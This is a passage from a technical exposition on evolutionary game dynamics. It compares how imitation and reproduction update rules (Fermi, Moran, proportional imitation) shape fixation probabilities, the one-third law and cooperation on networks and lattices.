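The bounds so far assume that players respond only to the present state. Aydogmus and Kang (2023), in *Deterministic Approximation of a Stochastic Imitation Dynamics with Memory*, extend Benaïm and Weibull's result to players who compare payoffs based on past shares, either at one earlier moment or averaged over a recent period. The probability of a deviation larger than ε still falls exponentially with N. The average time until everyone uses the same strategy still grows at least exponentially with N if the deterministic path ends up at an attractor where no strategy comes close to disappearing.

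The equation that the population follows is different, however. If players use proportional imitation but know only the payoffs from r units of time ago, the replicator equation for two strategies becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)·[u_1(t − r) − u_2(t − r)].

A delay doesn't change the rest points, but a long one can make a stable rest point unstable. In a Hawk–Dove game, when the share of Hawks passes the rest point, players are still reacting to the time when Hawks were rare, so the share keeps rising. For a game with a rest point at one third, Aydogmus and Kang found that the population settles if the delay is below about 4.7 units of time and oscillates if it is longer. Even when the population oscillates, the average share over time is still one third.

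They simulated this game with delays of 4 and 5 units, and at both delays 10,000 players followed the delayed equation more closely than 1,000 did. The oscillations at the longer delay are therefore not caused by the population's finite size, unlike the noise-driven cycles in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They also measured how long it took for one strategy to disappear in populations of 10 to 100 players, with 500 runs for each size. The logarithm of the average time rose roughly linearly with N, as the exponential bound suggests.

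## Which strategy takes over a finite population under each rule?

When players only copy each other, a state in which everyone uses the same strategy is absorbing, meaning the population can never leave it. Under the Fermi rule or the Moran process, a finite population without mutation always ends up in such a state, but the mean value equation does not determine which one. That depends on the ratio of T⁻ to T⁺, the probabilities that the number of players using a strategy falls or rises by one. Two rules with the same difference between T⁺ and T⁻ can have different ratios, and in some games this makes a different strategy win under each rule.

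### From single steps to a takeover

Let φ_j be the chance that strategy 1 takes over when j of the N players use it, so φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. In the next step the number rises, falls or stays the same, so

φ_j = T⁺_j·φ_(j+1) + T⁻_j·φ_(j−1) + (1 − T⁺_j − T⁻_j)·φ_j.

Rearranging gives

φ_(j+1) − φ_j = γ_j·(φ_j − φ_(j−1)), with γ_j = T⁻_j/T⁺_j.

The first user of strategy 1 therefore adds φ_1 to the chance of a takeover, the second adds γ_1·φ_1, the third γ_1·γ_2·φ_1, and so on. All N contributions must add up to 1. As Traulsen and Hauert show, this gives the fixation probability, the chance that a strategy started by one player spreads to everyone:

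φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1)).

If payoffs have no effect, every γ is 1 and the fixation probability is 1/N. Biologists say selection favours a mutant if its fixation probability is higher than 1/N.

The last of the N contributions, 1 − φ_(N−1), is the chance that a single user of strategy 2 takes over a population of strategy 1. Writing ρ_1 and ρ_2 for the two fixation probabilities, we get

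ρ_1/ρ_2 = the product of T⁺_j/T⁻_j over all j from 1 to N − 1.

### The ratio under each rule

- Fermi rule: γ = exp(−(u_1 − u_2)/K).
- Moran process: γ = f_2/f_1 = (1 − s + s·u_2)/(1 − s + s·u_1).
- Linear pairwise comparison: γ = [D − s(u_1 − u_2)]/[D + s(u_1 − u_2)].
- Proportional imitation with average payoffs: γ is zero when strategy 1 earns more and infinite when it earns less.

Suppose strategy 1 always earns 0.1 more than strategy 2, in a population of 100. The mean value equation predicts that it takes over from any starting share. Under the Fermi rule with K = 1, every γ is e^(−0.1) and the sum is a geometric series. A single mutant takes over with probability

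(1 − e^(−0.1))/(1 − e^(−10)) = 0.095.

This is far higher than the 0.01 probability for a neutral mutant, but the mutant still fails nine times out of ten, usually because its first few users switch away by chance. A mutant that always earns 0.1 less takes over about once in 210,000 attempts.

Under proportional imitation with average payoffs, the better strategy in this example always takes over, because no player abandons it. More generally, a mutant strategy that earns more than the resident strategy at every number of mutants always takes over, and one that earns less when it first appears never does. The Fermi rule approaches this behaviour as the noise disappears. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) calls this limit semi-deterministic, because the time to fixation remains random.

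In the Hawk–Dove example, neither strategy takes over under this rule, because a population of 100 stops changing once it has 25 Hawks. With 102 players, no number of Hawks gives the two strategies equal payoffs, so the population alternates between 25 and 26 Hawks forever. In *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift*, a separate parameter sets how often players with equal payoffs copy each other. If they sometimes copy each other, the population of 100 also keeps moving around 25 Hawks, but Hawks still never disappear.

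Under the other rules, one strategy eventually takes over, and it is almost always Dove, because eliminating the Hawks takes a much smaller fluctuation than eliminating the Doves. With 100 players, the chance that Hawks take over is on the order of e^(−100) under the Fermi rule with K = 1 and e^(−35) under the Moran process with s = 1.

The next table shows two other consequences of the ratio. While Hawks are rare, a Hawk earns about 6 and a Dove about 5, so γ is nearly constant. A lone Hawk's strategy then avoids early extinction with probability 1 − γ. Once Hawks are established, the average time until they disappear grows like exp(A·N), where A is the integral of ln(T⁺/T⁻) from x = 0 to x = 1/4.

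| Rule | Chance that a lone Hawk's strategy becomes established | Time until Hawks disappear grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation, average payoffs | 1 | They never disappear |
| Fermi, K = 1 | 0.63 | exp(0.125·N) |
| Linear pairwise comparison, s = 1 | 0.33 | exp(0.050·N) |
| Other person's success only | 0.20 | exp(0.030·N) |
| Moran, s = 1 | 0.17 | exp(0.024·N) |

Proportional imitation, linear pairwise comparison, and copying based on the other person's success all give the replicator equation, but the probability that a single Hawk takes over a finite population ranges from one in five to certainty, depending on the rule.

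### Weak selection and the one-third law

When payoffs have only a small effect, the ratio for most rules is approximately

γ_j ≈ 1 − β·Δ_j,

where Δ_j is u_1 − u_2 when j players use strategy 1. The strength β is 1/K for the Fermi rule, s for the Moran process and 2s/D for linear pairwise comparison. The product of the first k ratios is then about 1 − β(Δ_1 + … + Δ_k). Since Δ_j appears in N − j of these products, the fixation probability is

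φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β/N²)·Σ_j (N − j)·Δ_j.

The payoff difference has the most weight when mutants are few. Most mutant strategies die out early, so a population that starts with one mutant spends more steps with few mutants than with many.

For large N, the sum divided by N² becomes the integral of (1 − x)·Δ(x). The weights 1 − x add up to one half, and their average position is x = 1/3. Because Δ is a straight line in a two-player game, only its value at that point matters:

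φ_1 ≈ 1/N + (β/2)·Δ(1/3) = 1/N + (β/6)·(a + 2b − c − 2d).

Selection favours a mutant if its strategy would earn more than the other once one third of the population plays the mutant's strategy. In a coordination game, the tipping point must therefore be below one third. Nowak, Sasaki, Taylor and Fudenberg discovered this one-third law for the Moran process in 2004. It seems to contradict the replicator equation, under which a rare mutant in a coordination game always dies out.

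*Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) resolves the contradiction by showing that the one-third law holds when N times the selection intensity is small, and the older prediction holds when it is large. For example, take a coordination game with Δ = 5x − 1, which has its tipping point at 20 per cent, and the Fermi rule with K = 100. A lone mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral one in populations of up to about 1,200, but less likely in larger populations. Between these extremes there is no general threshold like one third, because the result depends on all the payoffs.

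Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, prove the corresponding results for the Moran process. If selection becomes weak before the population becomes large, the one-third law holds. If the population becomes large first, selection never favours a mutant that earns less when rare. In either order, strategy 1 has a higher fixation probability than strategy 2 if a + b > c + d. In a coordination game, this means that strategy 1's tipping point is below one half, and economists call such a strategy risk-dominant.

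### Why so many rules agree

Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010), in *Universality of weak selection*, explain the agreement between rules. Suppose a player copies another with probability g(Δ), where Δ is now the other's payoff minus her own. Any smooth function looks like a straight line near zero, so

γ = g(−Δ)/g(Δ) ≈ 1 − 2·[g′(0)/g(0)]·Δ.

The same holds for a Moran process with any smooth fitness function, except that the constant is f′(0)/f(0). Changing the rule therefore has the same effect as changing the selection intensity, so it cannot change which mutants selection favours.

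After rescaling, the fixation probabilities of pairwise comparison rules also match in the terms proportional to β², and differences appear only at β³. Moran processes can already differ at β², because those terms depend on the curvature of the fitness function and on the payoffs themselves.

The argument requires g(0) and g′(0) to be positive. Proportional imitation with average payoffs does not meet this condition because players with equal payoffs never copy each other, so g(0) = 0. Wu and colleagues also construct a smooth rule that does not meet it, with copying probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ³)). Its slope is zero at Δ = 0, so small payoff differences have almost no effect. For this rule, their formula gives a tipping-point threshold of about 0.377 in a large population, instead of one third.

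### How long a takeover lasts

The fixation probability depends only on the ratio of T⁻ to T⁺, but the time to fixation also depends on how often anything happens at all. If a lone mutant's strategy does take over, the average number of steps is

τ = Σ_k Σ_(l≤k) (φ_l/T⁺_l)·γ_(l+1)⋯γ_k,

with k running from 1 to N − 1. Without selection this is N(N − 1) for the Moran process and 2N(N − 1) for the Fermi rule, or 99 and 198 units of time for 100 players. The Fermi rule takes twice as long because a player with the same payoff as the person she meets copies her only half the time. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) finds that the two rules have the same fixation probabilities to first order but different times.

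For any rule that changes one player at a time, a lone mutant that takes over the population needs the same time on average whichever of the two strategies it uses. A constant payoff advantage for one strategy is an equal disadvantage for the other, so an advantage and an equal disadvantage must change this time by the same amount. To first order, their effects have opposite signs, so both must be zero.

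If strategy 1 is always ahead but its lead shrinks as it spreads, it takes over more slowly under weak selection than a neutral mutant would. Wu and colleagues show that this "stochastic slowdown" occurs under every smooth pairwise comparison rule. The slowdown is small where the weak-selection approximation holds. For example, with 100 players, K = 1,000 and a lead that falls from 2 to 1, a takeover under the Fermi rule lasts about 0.3 per cent longer than a neutral one. *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010) calculates fixation times for the Moran process, linear pairwise comparison and the Fermi rule without assuming weak selection.

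### Rare mutations

No takeover is final when mutations can occur, but if mutations are rare enough, the population nearly always returns to a uniform state before the next mutation. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) prove in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that we can then ignore the mixed states and treat the population as jumping between uniform ones. The probability of a jump from "all i" to "all j" is the probability that a j-mutant appears times the probability that it takes over.

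With two strategies and equal mutation rates, the ratio of the time spent at "all 1" to the time spent at "all 2" is therefore ρ_1/ρ_2. With more strategies, the share of time spent at each can be found by solving a small system of linear equations with one unknown per strategy. Fudenberg and Imhof give an example under the Moran process with three strategies, each the best reply to itself. The population spends 72, 6 and 22 per cent of its time on the three strategies when there are 10 players, and 8, 0 and 92 per cent when there are 50.

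Differences in mutation rates also affect which strategy prevails, even when all the rates are tiny. When Fudenberg and Imhof made users of the second strategy a hundred times less likely to mutate, the share of time that a population of 10 players spent using it rose from 6 to 87 per cent. Equal mutation rates are therefore a substantive assumption, particularly for people, who may make some mistakes more often than others.

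The method also requires that, without mutation, the population always leaves the mixed states. Proportional imitation with average payoffs violates this requirement in the Hawk–Dove game. The Fermi rule satisfies it, but Hawks and Doves coexist for so long that mutations must be extremely rare. With 100 players and K = 1, they would have to be much rarer than one in ten million revisions.

*Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof and extends the result to a somewhat wider class of processes. Models now commonly combine the Fermi rule with rare mutations, as in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025).

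### A stag hunt with two different winners

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a Stag player earns 6 with another Stag player and 1 with a Hare player, and a Hare player always earns 3.3. If x is the share of Stag players, a Stag player earns 1 + 5x on average, which equals the Hare player's 3.3 at the tipping point, x = 0.46.

With rare mutations, the strategy with the higher fixation probability wins. In a large population, the product of T⁺/T⁻ leads to the same integral as for the long-run distribution earlier:

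ln(ρ_Stag/ρ_Hare) ≈ N·∫ ln(T⁺/T⁻) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1.

Under the Fermi rule, the integral is the difference between the two strategies' arithmetic mean payoffs over all possible shares, divided by K. Stag's mean is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 and Hare's is 3.3, so Stag wins for every K.

Under the Moran process with s = 1, ln(T⁺/T⁻) is ln(1 + 5x) − ln 3.3. The average of a logarithm is the logarithm of the geometric mean. For Stag,

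∫ ln(1 + 5x) dx = (6·ln 6 − 5)/5 = 1.150,

which corresponds to a geometric mean of e^1.150 = 3.16. This is less than 3.3, so Hare wins.

The Moran process depends on ratios, so a payoff deficit hurts a strategy more than an equally large advantage helps it. A Hare player is 3.3 times as likely as a Stag player to reproduce when Stag is rare, but a Stag player is only 1.8 times as likely as a Hare player to reproduce when Stag is common.

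The reversal does not require a huge population. The next table gives exact results for 20 players who never play against themselves.

| Rule | Lone Stag player's strategy takes over | Lone Hare player's strategy takes over | Time spent on Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, K = 1 | 1 in 370,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 79% |
| Moran, s = 1 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 190 | 15% |

All four chances are far below the neutral 1 in 20, so the population rarely changes convention under either rule.

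Weakening selection in the Moran process restores the agreement. In a large population, Stag wins when s is below about 0.34 and Hare wins above that. Adding 3 to every payoff at s = 1 also makes Stag win. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* warns that results for weak selection need not hold for strong selection in finite populations.

All smooth pairwise comparison rules that depend only on the payoff difference favour Stag here, as long as players sometimes copy someone who earns less. Under such a rule, ln(T⁺/T⁻) at a difference of −Δ is the negative of its value at +Δ. The difference rises linearly from −2.3 to +2.7 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the values of ln(T⁺/T⁻) cancel except where the difference is between +2.3 and +2.7, and those remaining values favour Stag.

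Under proportional imitation with average payoffs, neither strategy can spread from a single mutant. Many mutations must occur in quick succession to raise Stag players to about 46 per cent of a Hare population, or Hare players to about 54 per cent of a Stag population. The first change needs fewer mutations, so Stag again takes over.

### Two rules with the same replicator equation

The rules compared in the stag hunt have different mean value equations, but even rules that share the replicator equation can favour opposite strategies. Sandholm, in *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, gives an example in which strategy 0 always earns 2 and strategy 1 earns 1 + 2x, where x is the share using strategy 1. The tipping point is x = 1/2, so rules based on payoff differences favour neither strategy in a large population.

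If players copy others in proportion to the other person's payoff, the population spends nearly all its time on strategy 0, because the geometric mean payoff is 2 for strategy 0 and only 1.91 for strategy 1. If they copy in proportion to their own dissatisfaction, measured as 4 minus their payoff, the geometric mean dissatisfaction is 2 for strategy 0 and 1.91 for strategy 1. Lower dissatisfaction favors strategy 1, so the population spends nearly all its time there, and everyone earns 3 instead of 2. Over any fixed period, however, a large population behaves almost identically under both rules.

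Sandholm's basic model replaces mutations with one committed player for each strategy, who never switches, so every strategy can always be copied. With mutations alone, the outcome can depend on whether they become rare before or after the population becomes large. In his Hawk–Dove example, the mixed rest point is at two thirds. With 100 players, the population is usually near that mixture at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, but usually has only one strategy at 10⁻⁷. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) gives conditions under which a single equilibrium is selected as mutations become rare and the population becomes large, for games with any number of strategies.

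Sandholm also studies innovative rules, in which players usually choose the better strategy but sometimes make mistakes. When payoffs are linear in x, the share of players choosing Stag, all the rules he considers select the risk-dominant strategy. When payoffs are curved, the rules can select different strategies. Suppose Hare always earns 2 and Stag earns 7x², so Stag is better once more than 53 per cent of players choose it. If all mistakes are equally likely, Hare is selected because more starting points lead to it. Under logit choice, where mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, Stag is selected because its payoff averaged over all values of x is 2.33, above Hare's 2.

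### Which rules always agree?

Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, looked for a fitness-based process and a copying rule that have the same fixation probabilities in every game and at every selection intensity. The two must have the same γ for all payoffs:

f(u_2)/f(u_1) = g(u_2 − u_1)/g(u_1 − u_2).

The right side depends only on the payoff difference, and exponential functions are the only smooth fitness functions whose ratios depend only on that difference. If the probabilities of copying in the two directions also add up to 1, the copying rule must be the Fermi rule, so the only such pair is a Moran process with fitness exp(u/K) and the Fermi rule with noise K.

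The usual Moran process, with fitness linear in payoff, has no equivalent among rules based on payoff differences. It does have one if players may respond to the two payoffs separately, with an i-player copying a j-player with probability f_j/(f_i + f_j). In the stag hunt, a Moran process with exponential fitness would favour Stag, so the reversal comes from how payoffs become fitness, not from the difference between reproduction and copying. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* likewise argues that a few natural assumptions leave only one way of turning payoffs into reproductive success when selection is not weak.

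Even the matching pair differs in speed. At 10 per cent Hawks with K = 1, the share of Hawks rises at 0.068 per unit of time under the Moran process with exponential fitness and at 0.026 under the Fermi rule. Wu and colleagues show that the values of T⁺ − T⁻ under any fitness-based process and any copying rule based on payoff differences differ in at least one game.

### Can a stable strategy still lose?

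The usual condition for evolutionary stability is that rare mutants earn less than the residents. In a finite population such mutants can still take over by chance, so Nowak and his co-authors also required a mutant's fixation probability to be below 1/N. Unlike the first condition, which depends only on the game, this one also depends on the update rule.

Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, ask whether the second condition becomes redundant in large populations. They study a snowdrift game in which each player in a group of n decides how much to contribute to a shared benefit. A player who contributes x earns B(τ) − C(x), where τ is the group's total contribution. Let X be a contribution that is stable in an infinite population, meaning that a rare mutant who contributes slightly more or less than X earns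 less than the residents, who contribute X.

If (2n − 1)·B″(nX) is smaller than C″(X), such mutants also earn less than the residents when common, and no selection process favours them in a large enough population. If it is larger, the mutants earn more than the residents when common, and some selection processes favour their fixation while others oppose it, however large the population. Molina and Earn also simulated a game with groups of five in a population of 200, with ten million runs for each mutant strategy. Selection opposed the mutants when they were rare but favoured their fixation.

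A larger population does not remove the problem because the mutants can be arbitrarily similar to the residents. Their payoffs then differ so little that selection is weak even when N is large. Such small differences also limit how much the choice of rule matters. The Moran process, the Fermi rule and linear pairwise comparison all favour the same mutants, those that would earn more than the residents if they made up one third of the population. Proportional imitation with average payoffs can give a different result, since a mutant that earns less than the residents at first then has no chance of taking over.

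## Does the rule matter more with fixed neighbours or simultaneous updating?

Fixed neighbours make the choice of rule matter much more. In a well-mixed population under weak selection, nearly all smooth rules favour the same strategies, but on a network even the order of birth and death can decide whether cooperation spreads. Simultaneous updating matters mainly under rules that respond sharply to small payoff differences, where it can turn a stable rest point into an endless oscillation.

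### Where the derivation breaks down

The master equation still holds when players meet and copy only their neighbours. But a configuration must now record each player's strategy, so 100 players with two strategies have about 10³⁰ configurations instead of 101. Players of the same strategy also have different switching rates if their neighbours differ, so we can no longer multiply one rate by n_i.

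Suppose 100 players sit in a ring, each meets one of her two neighbours at random, and all use the earlier artificial rule, in which Doves copy Hawks with probability 0.5 and Hawks copy Doves with probability 0.3. Each neighbouring Hawk-Dove pair then adds an average of ½ × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1 Hawks per unit of time. If the ten Hawks sit in a row, there are two such pairs, and the number of Hawks grows by 0.2 per unit of time. If no two Hawks are neighbours, there are 20 such pairs, and it grows by 2. In the well-mixed population it grew by 1.8. Hawks make up 10 per cent of the players in each case, so no equation that contains only the shares can give the right speed in all three.

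### Keeping track of pairs

The exact equation for a share now contains the number of neighbouring Hawk–Dove pairs. As in Helbing's equations for pair interactions, the equation for pairs contains triples, and so on. Pair approximation stops at pairs by assuming that, once we know the strategy of a player's neighbour, knowing the strategies of players beyond that neighbour doesn't help predict the player's own.

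*The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) applied this method to networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, k, with k greater than 2. It assumed weak selection, meaning that payoffs have little effect on updating. The shares of the strategies therefore change slowly, while their local arrangement settles quickly, so we can work out the arrangement as if players copied their neighbours at random.

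Let q(i|j) be the probability that a random neighbour of a j-player uses strategy i, and write it as

q(i|j) = x_i + θ(δ_ij − x_i),

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same strategy and 0 otherwise. If θ = 0, neighbours are no more alike than strangers. If θ = 1, they always match. A player who has just copied a neighbour certainly matches that neighbour. Her other k − 1 neighbours are two steps away from the person she copied, and over two steps the likeness falls to θ². The arrangement is in balance when

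kθ = 1 + (k − 1)θ².

One solution is θ = 1, where everyone uses the same strategy. The other is θ = 1/(k − 1), which gives the local frequencies that *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* quotes from Ohtsuki and Nowak. For example, with eight neighbours and 10 per cent Hawks, 23 per cent of a Hawk's neighbours are Hawks, compared with 9 per cent of a Dove's.

The approximation is exact only on an infinite network without loops. It works well on large random networks, where short loops are rare. It may be less accurate on a square lattice with eight neighbours, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other.

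### A replicator equation with different payoffs

Ohtsuki and Nowak compared three rules:

- Birth–death: an individual reproduces with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
- Death–birth: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with probabilities proportional to fitness.
- Imitation: a random player keeps her strategy or copies a neighbour, again with probabilities proportional to fitness.

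Write π_ij for the payoff of strategy i against strategy j. After substituting the local frequencies and rescaling time, they obtained

dx_i/dt = x_i·[Σ_j x_j(π_ij + m_ij) − ū].

This is the replicator equation with an extra term m_ij in the payoff table. The term depends on the rule, as Cassese (2018), in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*, sets out:

Birth–death: m_ij = (π_ii + π_ij − π_ji − π_jj)/(k − 2)

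Death–birth: m_ij = [(k + 1)π_ii + π_ij − π_ji − (k + 1)π_jj]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)]

Imitation: m_ij = [(k + 3)π_ii + 3π_ij − 3π_ji − (k + 3)π_jj]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)].

The extra term describes competition between neighbours. A strategy does better on a network if it earns a lot against itself, because its users tend to cluster, and if the other strategy earns little against it. Death–birth updating gives a strategy's payoff against itself much more weight than birth–death updating does. The term moves payoff from one strategy to the other, so the average payoff ū stays the same. All three terms shrink to zero as k grows.

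The Fermi rule gives the same equation as birth–death updating, although nobody in it is born or dies.

With two strategies, the extra term adds the constant m_12 to the payoff difference u_1 − u_2. For Hawks and Doves with eight neighbours, birth–death updating adds −1/3, which changes the difference from 1 − 4x to 2/3 − 4x and moves the rest point from 25 to 17 per cent Hawks. The next table shows the same calculation for the other rules and two other games. The first is the earlier stag hunt, where Stag earns 6 with Stag and 1 with Hare, and Hare always earns 3.3. The second is a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator gives up c so that her opponent gains b.

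| Population and rule | Hawks at the rest point | Stag players needed to tip the population | Cooperation spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 25% | 46% | Never |
| Eight neighbours, birth–death or Fermi | 17% | 45% | Never |
| Eight neighbours, imitation | 11% | 39% | b/c > 10 |
| Eight neighbours, death–birth | 9% | 38% | b/c > 8 |

Fixed neighbours do not always help cooperation. In the Snowdrift game, two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift each get a benefit b if at least one of them shovels, and the shovellers share a cost c. Death–birth and imitation updating always raise the share of drivers who shovel. Birth–death updating raises it only if b/c is above 3/2 and lowers it otherwise.

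The rule can also decide whether a mixture is stable. In standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the network changes only the speed of the dynamics. Ohtsuki and Nowak also give a version with uneven payoffs, in which a well-mixed population spirals outward. When each player has three neighbours, the population converges to a mixture of all three strategies under death–birth and imitation updating, but still spirals outward under birth–death updating.

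### Why the order of birth and death matters

The thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma come from a simple general result. In the same year, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that under weak selection in a large population, death–birth updating favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

Imitation updating favours cooperation only if b/c > k + 2, and birth–death updating never favours it. Favouring cooperation here also requires that a lone defector takes over with probability below 1/N.

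The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector who both live next to the same empty place. Whoever occupied that place affected both of them equally, and each has k − 1 other neighbours. Among these, the cooperator has on average (k − 1)θ = 1 more cooperator than the defector does, so she receives b more. She also loses c for each of her k neighbours, so her payoff is higher on average if b > kc.

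Under birth–death updating, the outcome depends on whether a cooperator or an adjacent defector reproduces first and replaces the other. The cooperator again has one more cooperator among her other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour, which cancels that advantage. Both receive the same benefits on average and only the cooperator bears the costs, so the defector always has the higher average payoff.

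The difference comes from the distance between competitors. Under death–birth updating, they are two steps apart, so a cooperator can benefit from her cluster without directly helping her rival. Under birth–death updating and the Fermi rule, her rival is a neighbour and gets her help. In a well-mixed population, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, so this distinction disappears.

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with a million runs for each setting, using 100 or 500 players, s = 0.01 and between two and ten neighbours. On rings, lattices and random networks, cooperation succeeded only when b/c exceeded k, though small populations sometimes needed a somewhat higher ratio. The results matched the rule better with 500 players than with 100. The match was slightly worse on scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours and k is the average number of neighbours.

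Later work replaces k with other measures of how connected players are. Cassese finds that in a network of large communities with different numbers of neighbours per player, cooperation prevails under death–birth updating if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours across the whole population. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) replace k with an "effective degree" for networks where some ties are stronger than others but every player's ties add up to the same total.

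How often each player revises also matters. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024) lets players revise at different rates. If everyone revises equally often, the threshold is close to the average number of neighbours. It falls below that number when, in each pair of players, the better-connected one revises less often, and it can rise when the better-connected one revises more often. In a well-mixed population, by contrast, letting everyone revise more often only speeds up the dynamics.

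Pair approximation also works for games with more than two players, such as contributing to a shared fund. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024) derives replicator equations for such games under weak selection. In the simplest equation, a strategy becomes more common if its users earn more on average than their immediate neighbours.

### Nowak and May's lattice

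The best-known model of players with fixed neighbours uses strong selection and a different rule. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put players of a Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice, where each player interacted with her eight neighbours and with herself. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned T from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were 0. After each round, all players simultaneously adopted the strategy of whoever had earned most in their neighbourhood, themselves included. Defectors would take over a well-mixed population, but on the lattice cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in changing, often symmetrical patterns.

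Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, replied to Nowak and May in 1993 that their result depended on simultaneous updating. They started with a single defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators and reproduced one of Nowak and May's patterns after 217 generations. When they let players update one at a time, with the same average number of updates, everyone defected within about a hundred generations. They argued that few social systems have a clock that makes everyone act at once.

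A calculation for T = 1.9 shows why the timing matters. Along a straight border between the two strategies, a defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 5.7. A cooperator on the border has five and also plays herself, so she earns 6. If all players update at once, the whole front row of defectors therefore switches to cooperation and the border advances.

If only one defector in that row switches, the defectors beside it have four cooperating neighbours and earn 7.6, while the highest-scoring cooperator in its neighbourhood earns 7. It goes back to defecting at its next update, so the border does not advance. Defectors can still advance, because a defector with five cooperating neighbours, such as one at the corner of a block, earns 9.5, and no cooperator can earn more than 9.

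Nowak and May's patterns are still relevant despite this. Szabó and Fáth consider simultaneous updating reasonable for species with distinct generations, or where the seasons synchronise reproduction. Huberman and Glance themselves found that if players update one at a time but react to old scores, longer delays lead to more cooperation.

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, answered in 1994 that cooperation also survives with one-at-a-time updates for other values of T. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (2009), they found that simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating give similar results for some values of T but different results between 1.8 and 2. The 2009 paper covers the range between the two schemes by letting each player update with a given probability in each step, and it reports evidence of an abrupt transition. *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular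 automata* (2014) describes similar work by Grilo and Correia and criticizes the frequent use of asynchronous updating without mention of it.

*On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024) still calls the patterns "simple artefacts" of simultaneous updating. That description is fair for the particular game Huberman and Glance simulated, but too strong for cooperation on lattices in general.

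### The same games under several rules

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) ran the most systematic comparison in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. In their games, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and a cooperator earns S against a defector, who earns T. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which gave 1,681 games. They simulated each game 100 times, with 10,000 players over 10,000 generations. They compared lattices in which each player had four, six or eight neighbours with random networks in which each player had the same number of neighbours.

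| Rule on an eight-neighbour lattice | Stag hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Much more cooperation | Somewhat less | Hardly any effect |
| Moran-like copying of neighbours | More, but a weaker effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Imitate the best | Almost full cooperation | Notably more | Notably more |

Only the imitate-the-best rule substantially helped cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Nowak and May used this rule, so their result depends as much on the rule as on the lattice. An earlier study by Hauert concluded that the effect of a lattice was almost independent of the rule. Roca and colleagues object that Hauert's study stopped after 48 generations, while populations of that size need well over a thousand to settle.

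The comparison also resolved a contradiction about the Snowdrift game. Killingback and Doebeli reported in 1996 that a lattice promotes cooperation in the equivalent Hawk–Dove game, but Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that a lattice often inhibits it. The 1996 paper used imitate the best, while the 2004 paper used proportional imitation. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues ran both rules with S = 2 − T. The lattice raised cooperation up to T ≈ 1.7 under imitate the best, but only up to about 1.15 under proportional imitation. At T = 1.5, where half of a well-mixed population cooperates, the lattice therefore raises cooperation under the first rule and lowers it under the second.

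Imitate the best has this effect because it is deterministic, so straight borders stay straight as they advance. These simulations leave out games against oneself, so when S = 0 a cooperator on the border earns 5 and a defector there earns 3T. If 5 > 3T, the cooperators advance one row per generation. A two-by-three block of cooperators is then enough to start a takeover, and a large random population nearly always contains one, so the starting share of cooperators hardly matters. Under proportional imitation, some players on the border switch before others and the border becomes ragged. Results in the stag hunt then depend on the starting share.

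Only some networks have these effects. On a square lattice with four neighbours per player, no two of a player's neighbours are neighbours of each other, and the results resemble those for random networks. With eight neighbours per player, about 43 per cent of the pairs of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and cooperators in a cluster support each other much more. According to the review, the best-response rule removes most of the network's influence.

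Roca and colleagues repeated everything with one-at-a-time updates. Under proportional imitation, the outcomes were virtually identical. Under the imitate-the-best rule, they differed mainly in a small set of Snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Huberman and Glance's game lies at the edge of that region.

These simulations use strong selection, so they do not contradict Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas. When Roca and colleagues weakened selection in the Fermi rule, the lattice had less influence, and its effects on the stag hunt and snowdrift games became more alike, as the formulas predict. But the b/c > k rule is unsuitable for a population in which small payoff differences decide who copies whom.

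### Everyone at once in a well-mixed population

Simultaneous updating can also change the outcome without any network. If each player meets one other and all of them revise at the same moment, a large population jumps from one share to the next:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + x(t)·(1 − x(t))·g,

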